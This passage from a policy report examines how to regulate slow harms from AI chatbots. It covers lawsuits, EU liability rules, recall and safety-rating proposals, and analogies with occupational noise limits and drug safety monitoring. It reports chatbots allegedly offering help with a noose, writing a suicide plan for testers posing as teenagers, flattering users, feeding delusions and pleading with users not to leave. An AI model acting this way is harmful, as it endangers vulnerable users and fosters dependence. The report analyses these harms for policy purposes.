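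Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, says courts have so far declined to treat companion output as protected speech. This is accurate, but the Florida judge left the question open, and it matters a great deal for slow harm. Sycophancy is harder to classify than a missing age check, which is plainly a matter of design, because users encounter sycophancy only as words, although it comes from how a company trains a model. Bernstein counts it as a functional feature, but a court might treat it as speech.

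The next major case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died. In their August 2025 complaint, his parents alleged that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him and offered to help design a noose (Goutbeek, 2026, *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*). OpenAI denies that it caused his death and has blamed misuse of the product. Goutbeek counts at least seven further suits against the company, some of which also allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions.

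These suits may make chatbots safer in a crisis, but they reveal little about mild, widespread harm. Lawyers who are paid only if they win need cases with large damages and vivid evidence, and a transcript about a noose is horrifying and easy to understand. The woman who stopped checking her chatbot's answers has no expenses to recover and nothing to show a jury. The suits also don't show how many similar users came to no harm. A settlement can end a case before either side has to publicly defend its account of what caused the harm.

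A California jury considered a closer case in March 2026, when it found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting and harming a young woman known as K.G.M. Bernstein notes that the jury based its verdict on the platforms' design, not on what other people had posted. The verdict shows that a jury can attribute harm to years of ordinary use. But K.G.M. had a serious injury, and one jury's finding about one person is weak evidence about everyone else.

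#### The new European rules on liability

The revised EU Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Unlike the General Product Safety Regulation, it expressly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

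Claimants can get compensation for "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, this means damage that a medical professional has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment. A depressive episode could qualify, but weaker judgement, a lost skill or a few neglected friendships would not.

The Directive also changes the rules of evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whatever the claimant shows is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

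This should help when the model is complicated, but less when the illness is common. In the earlier example of a modest rise in teenage depression, there was only about a 13% chance that a chatbot had caused a given user's illness. A court would hardly consider that likely, even with full access to the company's files. To win, a family would need more specific evidence, such as chat logs showing that the user's decline closely followed the conversations.

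Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. Keeping the evidence may be harder than meeting the deadline, because by 2040 it may be impossible to run the model a teenager used in 2027.

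### Recalling a chatbot

In a brief published in May 2026, Bernstein proposes that the US treat companion chatbots more like drugs and medical devices, rather than leave the problem to lawsuits. Regulators normally decide whether software is a medical device by its maker's intended use, so a companion sold as entertainment is not regulated as one. She would have them decide by its effect on health instead.

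Under her plan, a company would need approval before launching a companion. It would have to show that the product has working safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new body could recall any of the many companions already on the market. Companies would also have to report harms and changes in how people use their products, such as longer hours. This reporting requirement would fill part of the gap in section 15(b).

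Bernstein's best argument for a recall power is that it would hold all companies to the same minimum standard. Without it, a company that makes its AI companion less addictive may lose users to rivals that don't. Regulators would seldom have to use the power. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because manufacturers know that regulators could order one.

Pre-market approval is the weakest part of the plan. A company can test before launch whether a chatbot responds properly to a suicidal user, but it can't show in a few weeks that the chatbot won't displace friendships over a year. The model would probably be replaced before a trial long enough to show this had ended. The regulator would have to rely on short-term measures, such as attachment after a month, without knowing how well they predict later harm. Bernstein also overstates the evidence. She cites OpenAI's research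 with MIT as finding that heavy use increases loneliness, but participants in that trial chose how much to use the chatbot, so the loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

Recall is more practical for a chatbot than for a physical product. The manufacturer of a dangerous toy has to find the buyers and persuade them to return it, but a chatbot company can change its model for everyone overnight. Carmakers now fix some faults in a similar way, with a remote software update, while the road safety agency monitors the repair.

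The regulator still has to say what the defect is, which is easy in some cases. De Freitas and colleagues, in a study that Bernstein cites, describe companions that plead with users who try to leave, with lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" It is hard to see what a user gains from this pleading, and a company could remove it without withdrawing the companion.

Warmth is more like the sharpness of a knife, because it may comfort a lonely user for the same reason that it makes the user attached. The British trial of warmer models found more attachment but no detectable loss of emotional health, so a regulator would struggle to call warmth a defect for adults. The regulator might reasonably be stricter with children, since the CPSC's criteria include who is exposed to the risk.

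Bernstein also argues that proposed laws to keep minors off companion chatbots, such as the federal GUARD Act, are really recalls, because a company could bring its product back once it had made it safe. The comparison is politically useful, but it obscures how these bills differ from an ordinary recall. An ordinary recall concerns a fault in a particular product, and the company can sell the product again once it has fixed the fault. These bills treat simulated companionship itself as the fault, so a company could return with a homework helper for minors but not a companion.

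Some of those users would grieve. People mourned when Replika removed erotic role play and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and both companies partly reversed course. Bernstein sees such distress as a reason to act quickly, before more people become attached. That is sensible for new products, but a recall would also distress existing users, and it could do some of them more harm than good. Goutbeek proposes that companies prepare end-of-life plans and let users take their data to another service. A regulator could also phase in changes where the danger isn't urgent. It should not back down merely because users complain, since the products that create the most dependence would then be the hardest to withdraw.

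### Safety ratings and the Digital Fairness Act

A gentler option is to publish how safe each chatbot is and let people choose. Goutbeek, writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, models this on the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), an independent body that has crash-tested new cars and published star ratings since 1997. At that time, EU law required only a basic frontal crash test. Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but after it gave the Rover 100 one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making the car.

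The ratings seem to track real safety. In one comparison with crash data, the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Goutbeek also cites Euro NCAP's own estimate that it helped save 78,000 lives in its first 20 years. That estimate deserves more caution because cars were becoming safer for other reasons too.

A similar body for chatbots could test how they respond in a crisis, whether they flatter users, how they react when someone wants to leave, and whether they behave equally well in all 24 official EU languages. It could also run long conversations, because a short test could miss some failures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write a suicide plan and note after 65 minutes.

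Ratings would probably work less well for chatbots than for cars, because car buyers generally want safety, while many chatbot users prefer to be flattered. A poor score for sycophancy might put off few adults, though parents and schools could pay attention. A bigger problem is that nobody has checked chatbot scores against later harm, as researchers checked Euro NCAP's star ratings against crashes, so a chatbot could score well for its replies and still leave its users lonelier after a year.

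Goutbeek wants the EU to support such ratings through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on deceptive and addictive design. As of April 2026, he expected the European Commission to propose it in the second half of the year. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the law will not protect anyone soon.

He would use the Act to stop companies from blocking independent tests and to make them show their ratings to customers. He would also ban advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements on the free version of ChatGPT, and a company that earns money from advertising gains when people talk for longer and reveal more. A company that charges a subscription has less reason to prolong conversations, because each additional answer adds to its costs.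 The ban would address a motive for harmful design without requiring proof that a particular design caused harm. But some people might lose free access, and the ban would be difficult to confine to emotional support, since people use the same chatbot to find recipes and to cope with a divorce.

Goutbeek identifies another obstacle that the EU could remove more easily. A researcher who wants to study how a chatbot affects psychiatric patients may first have to register it and get it approved as a medical device, even though the same patients can use it at home without either step. He proposes letting researchers study any use that is already legal.

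### The Federal Trade Commission

One US consumer protection law, the FTC Act, already clearly covers software. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it gather information, and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

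A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which comes close to describing diffuse harm, but emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would therefore find it easier to act against a companion app that uses guilt to sell subscriptions, because it can measure the money users lose, than against one that leaves its users a little more isolated.

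## How does occupational health limit long-term exposure at work?

Employers usually know how many hours a worker spends beside a loud machine, whereas consumer agencies seldom know how much of a product each person uses. The law also holds employers responsible for what those hours do to the worker. For decades, occupational health has relied on this knowledge and legal responsibility to deal with noise, lead, silica dust and other hazards that injure people gradually over many shifts.

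### Limits, action levels and tests

An *exposure limit* caps how much of a hazard a worker may receive, often as an average over an eight-hour shift, so a worker may spend an hour in a noisy room if the rest of the day is quiet. An *action level* is lower, often half the limit. Exposure between the two is legal, but the employer must start measuring it and checking on the workers.

*Health surveillance* means testing exposed workers repeatedly for early signs of damage. US employers must test the blood of many workers who handle lead, and move anyone with too much lead in their blood to other work. The worker keeps full pay for up to 18 months, since few people would want to take a test that could cost them their wages. Since January 2026, employers in the Australian state of New South Wales have had to test the hearing of workers exposed to hazardous noise, at three months and then every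 two years, according to Action OHS's *WHS regulatory updates Australia January 2026* (2026).

The *hierarchy of controls* ranks the ways to reduce a hazard. Removing the hazard ranks highest, followed by replacing it with something safer, engineering changes such as a soundproof enclosure, changes to working practices such as shorter turns at the machine, and finally protective equipment. An enclosure still works when everybody is tired and behind schedule, while earplugs depend on each worker wearing them properly, all day, for years.

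### How the US noise rule works

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, allows an average of 90 decibels over eight hours. Each extra 5 decibels halves the permitted time. At a level of L decibels, the permitted hours T are:

T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

This gives 8 hours at 90 decibels, 4 hours at 95 and 2 hours at 100. To find a worker's dose for the day, the employer divides the hours spent at each level by the hours permitted at that level, adds the results and multiplies by 100. A worker who spends four hours at 90 decibels, one hour at 95 and the rest of the shift somewhere quiet has a dose of:

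100 × (4/8 + 1/4) = 75%

The limit is 100%, so this shift is legal. But it exceeds the action level of 50%, so the employer must monitor the noise, offer hearing protection and training, and provide free hearing tests every year. Each result is compared with the worker's first test. If hearing in either ear has worsened by an average of 10 decibels at three specified frequencies, the employer may repeat the test within 30 days. If the loss is real and work contributed to it, the employer must make sure the worker uses protection that fits.

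OSHA's formula contains a policy choice. It halves the permitted time every 5 decibels, although the energy in a sound doubles about every 3. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body, therefore recommends halving the time every 3 decibels, starting from a limit of 85. By that formula, the same shift comes to about 285% of the permitted dose. NIOSH estimated in 1998 that a working lifetime at 90 decibels would cause hearing impairment in about one worker in four. OSHA has kept its limit anyway, so workers can lose hearing even if their employers never exceed it. The annual tests matter partly because the limit is too high to prevent this.

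Cost has also weakened the hierarchy of controls. The noise rule requires employers to use feasible engineering or scheduling changes before relying on earplugs, but since 1983 OSHA's enforcement policy has let many of them rely on earplugs instead if they are cheaper and effective. OSHA proposed to end this policy in 2010 and withdrew the proposal three months later, after employers objected.

### Hazards without an agreed dose

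A typist's risk of wrist injury depends on force, posture, pace and rest, and nobody has combined these into a unit like the decibel. OSHA's November 2000 ergonomics rule used rough screening questions instead. If a worker reported an injury or persistent symptoms, the employer had to check whether the job involved, for example, more than four hours a day of steady keyboard or mouse use, or repeating the same motion every few seconds for more than two hours in a row. If it did, the employer might have to analyse the job and reduce the hazard. Workers could still type for more than four hours, so the four-hour figure worked more like an action level than a limit.

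OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $4.5 billion a year and bring benefits of $9.1 billion. Business groups put the cost far higher and called the rule vague. In January 2001, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that repetitive and forceful work contributes to these injuries. Congress repealed the rule that March, before most of its requirements applied, using a law that also stops OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. A change of president probably contributed more to the repeal than scientific doubt did, but the lack of an agreed dose made the rule easier to attack. OSHA can still act against serious ergonomic hazards under its general powers, one employer at a time.

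*Psychosocial hazards* are features of work that can damage mental health, such as an excessive workload or having little say over how to do the job. Australian regulators handle them without a numerical limit. SafeWork NSW's *Have your say on healthy work* notes that the state's regulations oblige employers to consider psychological health when they design systems of work. *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, by the law firm Mallesons, describes the usual method, in which a business identifies the hazards, assesses the risks, consults the workers, and then eliminates each risk if reasonably practicable or minimises it if not.

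Regulators can enforce such a duty. SafeWork NSW, the state's regulator, can issue a prohibition notice, which orders a business to stop an activity that puts workers' health at serious risk, and the state's safety law defines health to include psychological health. Consultation can also reveal hazards that nobody had thought to measure. But an employer and an inspector can disagree in good faith about whether a workload is excessive, because no instrument measures workload the way a meter measures noise.

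### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

In February 2026 New South Wales became the first Australian state to pass a law applying this approach specifically to software. The NSW Government presented the law as a response to a parliamentary inquiry that visited an Amazon distribution centre and reported in 2022. During the debate, Treasurer Daniel Mookhey said digital platforms had told drivers and delivery riders to make illegal U-turns, according to SmartCompany's *The Debate Over NSW Workplace AI Oversight Laws, Explained* (2026).

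NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) adds to the primary duty of care that businesses owe their workers. A business must now ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that workers' health and safety "is not put at risk from the use of digital work systems". The bill defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform".

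A separate duty, in section 21A, requires a business to ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that "the allocation of work by a digital work system" does not endanger a worker. The business must consider whether the allocation creates any of these risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
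- unlawful discrimination.

SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that the primary duty extends to workers whose activities a business influences or directs, which could include people who work through an app. Penalties for the most serious breaches include a fine of about A$2.3 million, ten years in prison or both, according to the law firm alliance L&E Global (2026).

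The workload duty in section 21A suits gradual harm unusually well because it makes the business consider a driver's whole load. A rule that assessed each decision separately would allow the business to keep adding single parcels to the driver's round, since each one adds little work, even though forty more may exhaust the driver.

However, the listed risks all concern software that manages people, not software that people come to depend on. The primary duty is broader, but a doctor who can no longer spot a growth without AI is not ill, and the danger is to her patients. The state's existing safety law also requires businesses not to endanger other people through their work, so a regulator could perhaps use this against a hospital that let its doctors' skills decay.

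The Act also gives union officials who hold a safety permit a new power to require a business to provide "reasonable assistance" in accessing and inspecting a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach. The officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow guidelines from SafeWork NSW. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770, according to Mallesons, but it need not help if doing so would break another law.

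The Act received assent on February 18, 2026, but by June only the provisions for preparing and issuing the guidelines were in force. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, everything else will begin on a date the government announces, at least a month after the guidelines appear. The law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act differently and thinks the duties on businesses could begin sooner. The changes could also be repealed, as the ergonomics rule was, because the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal them if they win the next election, due in March 2027.

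#### What employers and safety professionals objected to

Most of the anger was about union access. The Business Council's *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* warned that union officials could see emails, payroll files and health records. Mookhey replied that they could not go on a "fishing expedition", because a system has to be relevant to the suspected breach. SafeWork NSW adds that permit holders could already inspect digital systems, and that the Act only adds a power to demand help. Both replies are fair, but a rostering system may contain the medical reasons why someone can't work nights. The guidelines will affect how well the law protects those details.

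In *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026), Business NSW wanted to give access only to government inspectors. This would reduce the privacy risk, but workers would have to wait for an inspector with the time and technical knowledge to investigate.

Businesses also complained about the definition. The chair of a small-business council objected in Dynamic Business' *NSW's new digital systems law could catch every spreadsheet your business uses* that the draft covered everyday tools. Parliament deleted the word "software", but a spreadsheet formula that fills a weekly roster is still arguably an algorithm.

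The best objection came from safety professionals. Celia Antonovsky, chair of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, argued in its *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026) that an impossible target exhausts a driver equally whether a manager or an algorithm set it, and that the underlying problem is badly designed work. Many commentators likewise thought the existing duty already covered AI. The government replied that the law would put this "beyond doubt", as quoted by Mallesons. Sophie Cotsis, the minister responsible, said the law made clear that managers who delegate tasks to an algorithm answer for the human impact, according to OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*.

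Antonovsky is right about the fatigue. But an investigator can ask a manager why the target went up, and needs access to the system and someone who can explain it to learn why an algorithm raised it. The algorithm may also raise the target again next month, after the business has finished its risk assessment. The new duties therefore add little to the old one, and the disputed inspection power probably adds the most.

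Business NSW's complaint that the state had departed from national law may matter less in time. A review of Australia's model safety laws has called for a national strategy on AI that covers surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). The state's minister must review the Act if the model laws come to cover the same matters.

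### Applying the hierarchy to AI

The Polish study found that experienced doctors detected fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after the introduction of software that highlights them. If that decline was real, a hospital could respond at any level of the hierarchy of controls.

| Type of control | Noise | Colonoscopy software |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Stop using the machine | Stop using the software |
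| Substitution | Buy a quieter machine | Use software that prompts a closer look without marking the spot |
| Engineering | Enclose the machine | Delay the marks for a few seconds so that the doctor looks first |
| Working practices | Shorten turns at the machine | Schedule regular practice without the software |
| Personal precautions | Give out earplugs | Tell doctors to stay alert |

Removing the hazard ranks highest for noise because noise has no benefit. Software that finds cancers does, so a hospital that abandoned it to preserve its doctors' skills might harm more patients than it protected. The rest of the ranking applies better to AI. In the trial with Turkish students, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the loss in learning without relying on anyone's self-discipline. The EU AI Act's requirement to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias does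 rely on self-discipline, so it belongs near the bottom of the table, alongside earplugs.

Health surveillance is probably the most useful part of occupational health to apply to AI, because it doesn't require a unit of dose. A hospital can check whether its doctors' skills are declining even if it doesn't know how much AI use is too much.

### A skill check for doctors who use AI

Aviation already does something similar. Airline pilots take regular tests in simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it had found an increase in manual handling errors.

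In colonoscopy, switching the software off for some examinations and counting how often each doctor finds an adenoma is an impractical way to check individual doctors, because their results vary too much by chance. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations by one doctor before the software arrived and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish study found, at the usual 5% significance level. The patients in the later examinations would also go without whatever help the software gives. Pooling results from all the hospital's doctors would reveal a general decline, but not which doctors needed help.

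Recorded video would work better for individual doctors. Suppose each doctor watches 200 short clips before the software arrives. A confirmed adenoma appears in 100 of them and the rest have none, so nobody can score well by reporting a growth every time. Every six months, the doctors take a new, equally difficult test without AI. One of them normally finds 88 of the 100 adenomas.

The hospital could copy the two levels of the noise rule. If she finds at least 5 fewer than on her first test, she gets regular practice without the software, and the hospital reviews how she uses it. If she finds at least 10 fewer, she takes a second test within 30 days and retrains if that test confirms the drop.

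| Her true skill | Chance of scoring at least 5 lower | Chance of scoring at least 10 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 88 in 100 | About 16% | About 2% |
| Down to 78 in 100 | About 85% | About 54% |

The retraining threshold alone would miss nearly half of the doctors with a serious decline at any one test. The lower threshold catches most of them, but it also flags about one in six doctors whose skill hasn't changed, so its consequences have to be harmless and easy to bear, such as an hour of extra practice rather than a report to the medical regulator.

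Doctors will resist even a good test if a bad result can end their careers. The hospital could guarantee their pay while they retrain, following the example of the lead rule. It should also compare results across doctors. If only one doctor in twenty gets worse results, she may need practice, but if fifteen do in the year after the software arrives, the likelier cause is the software or how the hospital uses it, and sending all fifteen on a course would wrongly blame them.

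The check has weaknesses. People look harder when they know they are being tested, so a doctor could pass every six months and still miss growths during routine work. Someone also has to keep producing clips of equal difficulty. Nobody has yet shown that retraining restores a skill lost in this way, but recovery is more likely than with hearing loss from noise, which is often already permanent when a test finds it.

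### Where the comparison breaks down

Hours measure noise exposure well because sound affects the ear whatever its purpose, but they are a poor measure of AI exposure. A doctor who examines the bowel carefully before looking at the software's marks may lose no skill in a thousand hours, while one who only waits for the marks may lose a good deal in fifty. The share of cases in which someone sees the AI's answer before forming their own might be a better measure. Software could record it, but no study has tested whether it predicts a loss of skill. Until one does, a limit on hours of AI use at work would be close to arbitrary.

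Employers using AI are also often paying for the exposure itself, whereas factory owners don't want noise, even if they put up with it because quieter machines cost money. A warehouse buys scheduling software so that people will work faster, and a firm may be content for its staff to lose a skill if it can then hire cheaper replacements. The New South Wales Act leaves the business to judge first whether a workload is "excessive or unreasonable", so outside inspection is more important than it is for noise.

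Most people with the habits that worry researchers have no employer involved in their AI use. The woman who stopped checking her chatbot's answers has no baseline test, no safety representative and nobody with a duty to notice the change. The nearest substitute for an employer is the chatbot's provider, which could limit her time or monitor how she uses the service but can't require her to be tested twice a year on how well she thinks without the chatbot.

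## How does drug safety monitoring find harms that trials miss?

People take most long-term medicines at home, and months may pass before a doctor sees them again. Regulators still discover some of the slow harms these medicines cause through *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. The best-known case is rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. An estimated 80 million people had taken it by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because a trial had found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

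### What trials can miss

Before a company can sell a medicine for long-term use, it has to test the drug on enough people, for long enough, to find the common side effects. For conditions that don't threaten life, the usual minimum comes from ICH E1, a guideline that regulators in the US, Europe and Japan agreed in 1994. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) recommends testing the drug on about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency still lists the guideline as current in *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

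Suppose none of the 1,500 people develops liver failure. If each person's risk is p, the chance that no one develops it is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 500. A higher risk would probably have produced at least one case, but the company can't rule out a lower one. If 10 million people then take the drug, a risk of 1 in 500 means 20,000 cases of liver failure.

The general version is the *rule of three*. If an event happens to none of n people, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

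Even 1 in 500 is too reassuring for slow harms, because most of the 1,500 people take the drug for less than six months. Only 100 have to take it for a year, so a year without a serious reaction among them rules out only risks above 3%. Nobody has to take it for longer. The guideline's rationale is that most side effects first appear within a few months, though it admits that the information on this was incomplete. It recommends larger or longer studies in some circumstances, such as when related drugs have caused late reactions or when a drug might add to an illness that is already common.

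The rule of three doesn't help with heart attacks, because some participants will have one whether or not they take the drug. The company has to compare the number in the drug group with the number in a placebo group. Suppose 600 people take rofecoxib for six months and another 600 take a placebo. At the rates Merck's later trial found, we would expect about 4.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the drug group and 2.3 in the placebo group. Even so, there is about a one-in-four chance that the drug group would have no more events than the placebo group.

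### Reports from doctors and patients

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report *adverse events* to the regulator or the manufacturer. An adverse event is any harm that occurs after someone takes the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. This is called *spontaneous reporting* because it depends on people choosing to send reports. The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, compared with 781,619 in 2011, according to *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026).

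To find patterns in so many reports, regulators use *disproportionality analysis*, which looks for events that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure, and the one that the EMA uses in its own database, is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
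| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 98,500 | 99,000 |

The ratio is:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (30/1,000) / (500/99,000) ≈ 5.9

The event therefore makes up 3% of the reports about this drug but about 0.5% of the reports about all the others. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed investigating a drug-event pair if there are at least three cases, the ratio of these two percentages is at least 2, and a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, gives at least 4. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 112.

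Evans and colleagues tried this on 15 new drugs in the UK's database and got 481 alerts. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80 alerts, needed further investigation. It is encouraging that the method picked out so many real side effects from reports alone, but the known ones may have been easier to detect, because doctors more readily report a reaction they know the drug can cause.

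#### Why the ratio is not a risk

A ratio of 5.9 does not mean that the drug makes the event 5.9 times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether the 30 reports came from 10,000 users or 10 million. It also depends on how many reports the drug's other side effects generate. If another 1,000 people reported a different side effect, the event would make up 30 of 2,000 reports and the ratio would fall to about 3, even though the same number of people had suffered the event.

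The ratio gives reviewers a reason to investigate. They read the individual reports and check whether the link is new and whether something else explains it. If the evidence holds up, they have a *safety signal*, which is evidence strong enough to justify further study of a possible new link between a product and a harm. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) complain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that many published studies skip this step and present the ratio as a finding about risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that regulators also tell companies in their guidance not to use reporting rates to state how common a side effect is.

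The reports often lack basic facts. Four assessors working with Heckmann and colleagues reviewed 723 American reports and couldn't judge whether the event came after the treatment in 99% of them, because the treatment dates were missing. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 often inferred from context that the event had come after the treatment. AI can speed up the reading, but it can't recover dates that nobody recorded. In Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, a person who scored evidence gathered by AI agents reached the same overall verdict as the experts for 79% of drug-event pairs.

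#### Too few reports, then too many

Most side effects never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), covered 37 studies in 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. The median share left unreported was 94%. For serious reactions, it was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals. Doctors' knowledge and beliefs about reporting partly explain this, according to earlier research that García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues set out to update in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

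Multiplying the number of reports to correct for underreporting gives an unreliable estimate, because the share of cases that go unreported varies widely between studies. If doctors report 6% of cases, 30 reports represent 500 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, so 30 reports could represent anywhere from about 170 to 1,500 cases.

Underreporting would not change the ratio if it were equally common for every drug and event, but what people report depends partly on the news. Suppose a newspaper links the drug in the example to the event, and 60 more patients who had already suffered it send in reports. The ratio jumps from 5.9 to about 17, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Cutroneo and colleagues describe such a surge in reports of heart failure with a group of diabetes drugs, which followed warnings and publications although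 nobody had established a link. Publicity can also affect reports about similar products. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin for causing severe muscle damage, people reported more muscle damage with similar drugs. More recent research suggests that publicity distorts the search for signals less than experts once feared.

### How rofecoxib's harm came to light

The first strong evidence against rofecoxib came from a trial. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, which compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. One explanation was that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, and another was that naproxen prevented them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't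 show which was right, and the second explanation initially prevailed. Rofecoxib's label didn't carry warnings about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002, almost two years after the FDA received the results.

The APPROVe trial ended the argument over whether rofecoxib damaged the heart, although Merck ran it to find out whether the drug could stop growths from returning in the bowel. It was a good test of heart damage because it compared the drug with a placebo over three years of treatment. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,287 people took 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 took the placebo. A committee confirmed the heart attacks, strokes and other events involving blood clots or blocked arteries without knowing who had taken the drug.

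Such events occurred in 46 people in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group, or 1.50 and 0.78 for every 100 people treated for a year. The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), and the difference in rates amounts to about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 on the drug and 9 on the placebo. Ten people died in each group. The increase may have been much larger for people who already had heart disease, but the trial included so few of them that the confidence interval for their relative risk ran from 1.36 to 416.

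The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and APPROVe ended on September 30, 2004, about two months early. Merck announced the withdrawal the same day.

#### The dispute over 18 months

Bresalier and colleagues originally wrote that the extra risk from Vioxx became apparent only after 18 months. If true, this would have made many of the thousands of lawsuits Merck was facing much weaker. Merck argued in court that short-term use was safe, according to *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (Prakash, 2006).

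In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the claim, in a Vioxx trial it had published, that risk rose only after 18 months. The claim relied on a statistical test of whether the relative risk changed during the trial. According to the paper, the test used the logarithm of time, but Merck had used time itself. The correction, reproduced in *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006), gives a P value of 0.07 for the specified test, up from 0.01 and above the conventional 5% threshold. The journal's statistical consultant concluded that nobody could infer from the data that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006). Merck stood by its position.

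Some coverage then overstated the opposite case. HealthDay reported that the error indicated a difference between the groups before 18 months, but a P value of 0.07 is weak evidence for a delay and doesn't count against one.

Counting more events gave better evidence against a delay. The original analysis left out events that happened more than two weeks after a participant stopped taking the drug. According to another HealthDay report, the groups seemed to diverge after four to six months when the investigators included those events, though there were too few to be sure. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), used a somewhat different set of outcomes and counted 59 people with an event in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change much over time, and the data were consistent with a risk that rose early and lasted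 for a year after people stopped taking the drug.

Researchers need much more data to say when a harm begins than to say that it exists. APPROVe's original 72 events were enough to show that rofecoxib was dangerous, but dividing them by month left too few in each period to compare. Similarly, a companion chatbot trial that found no harm until later would probably have too little data to show that the first few months were harmless. Using a two-week cut-off like APPROVe's could also mislead studies of AI, because it relies on harm ending soon after exposure does.

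#### Why reports were a poor way to find it

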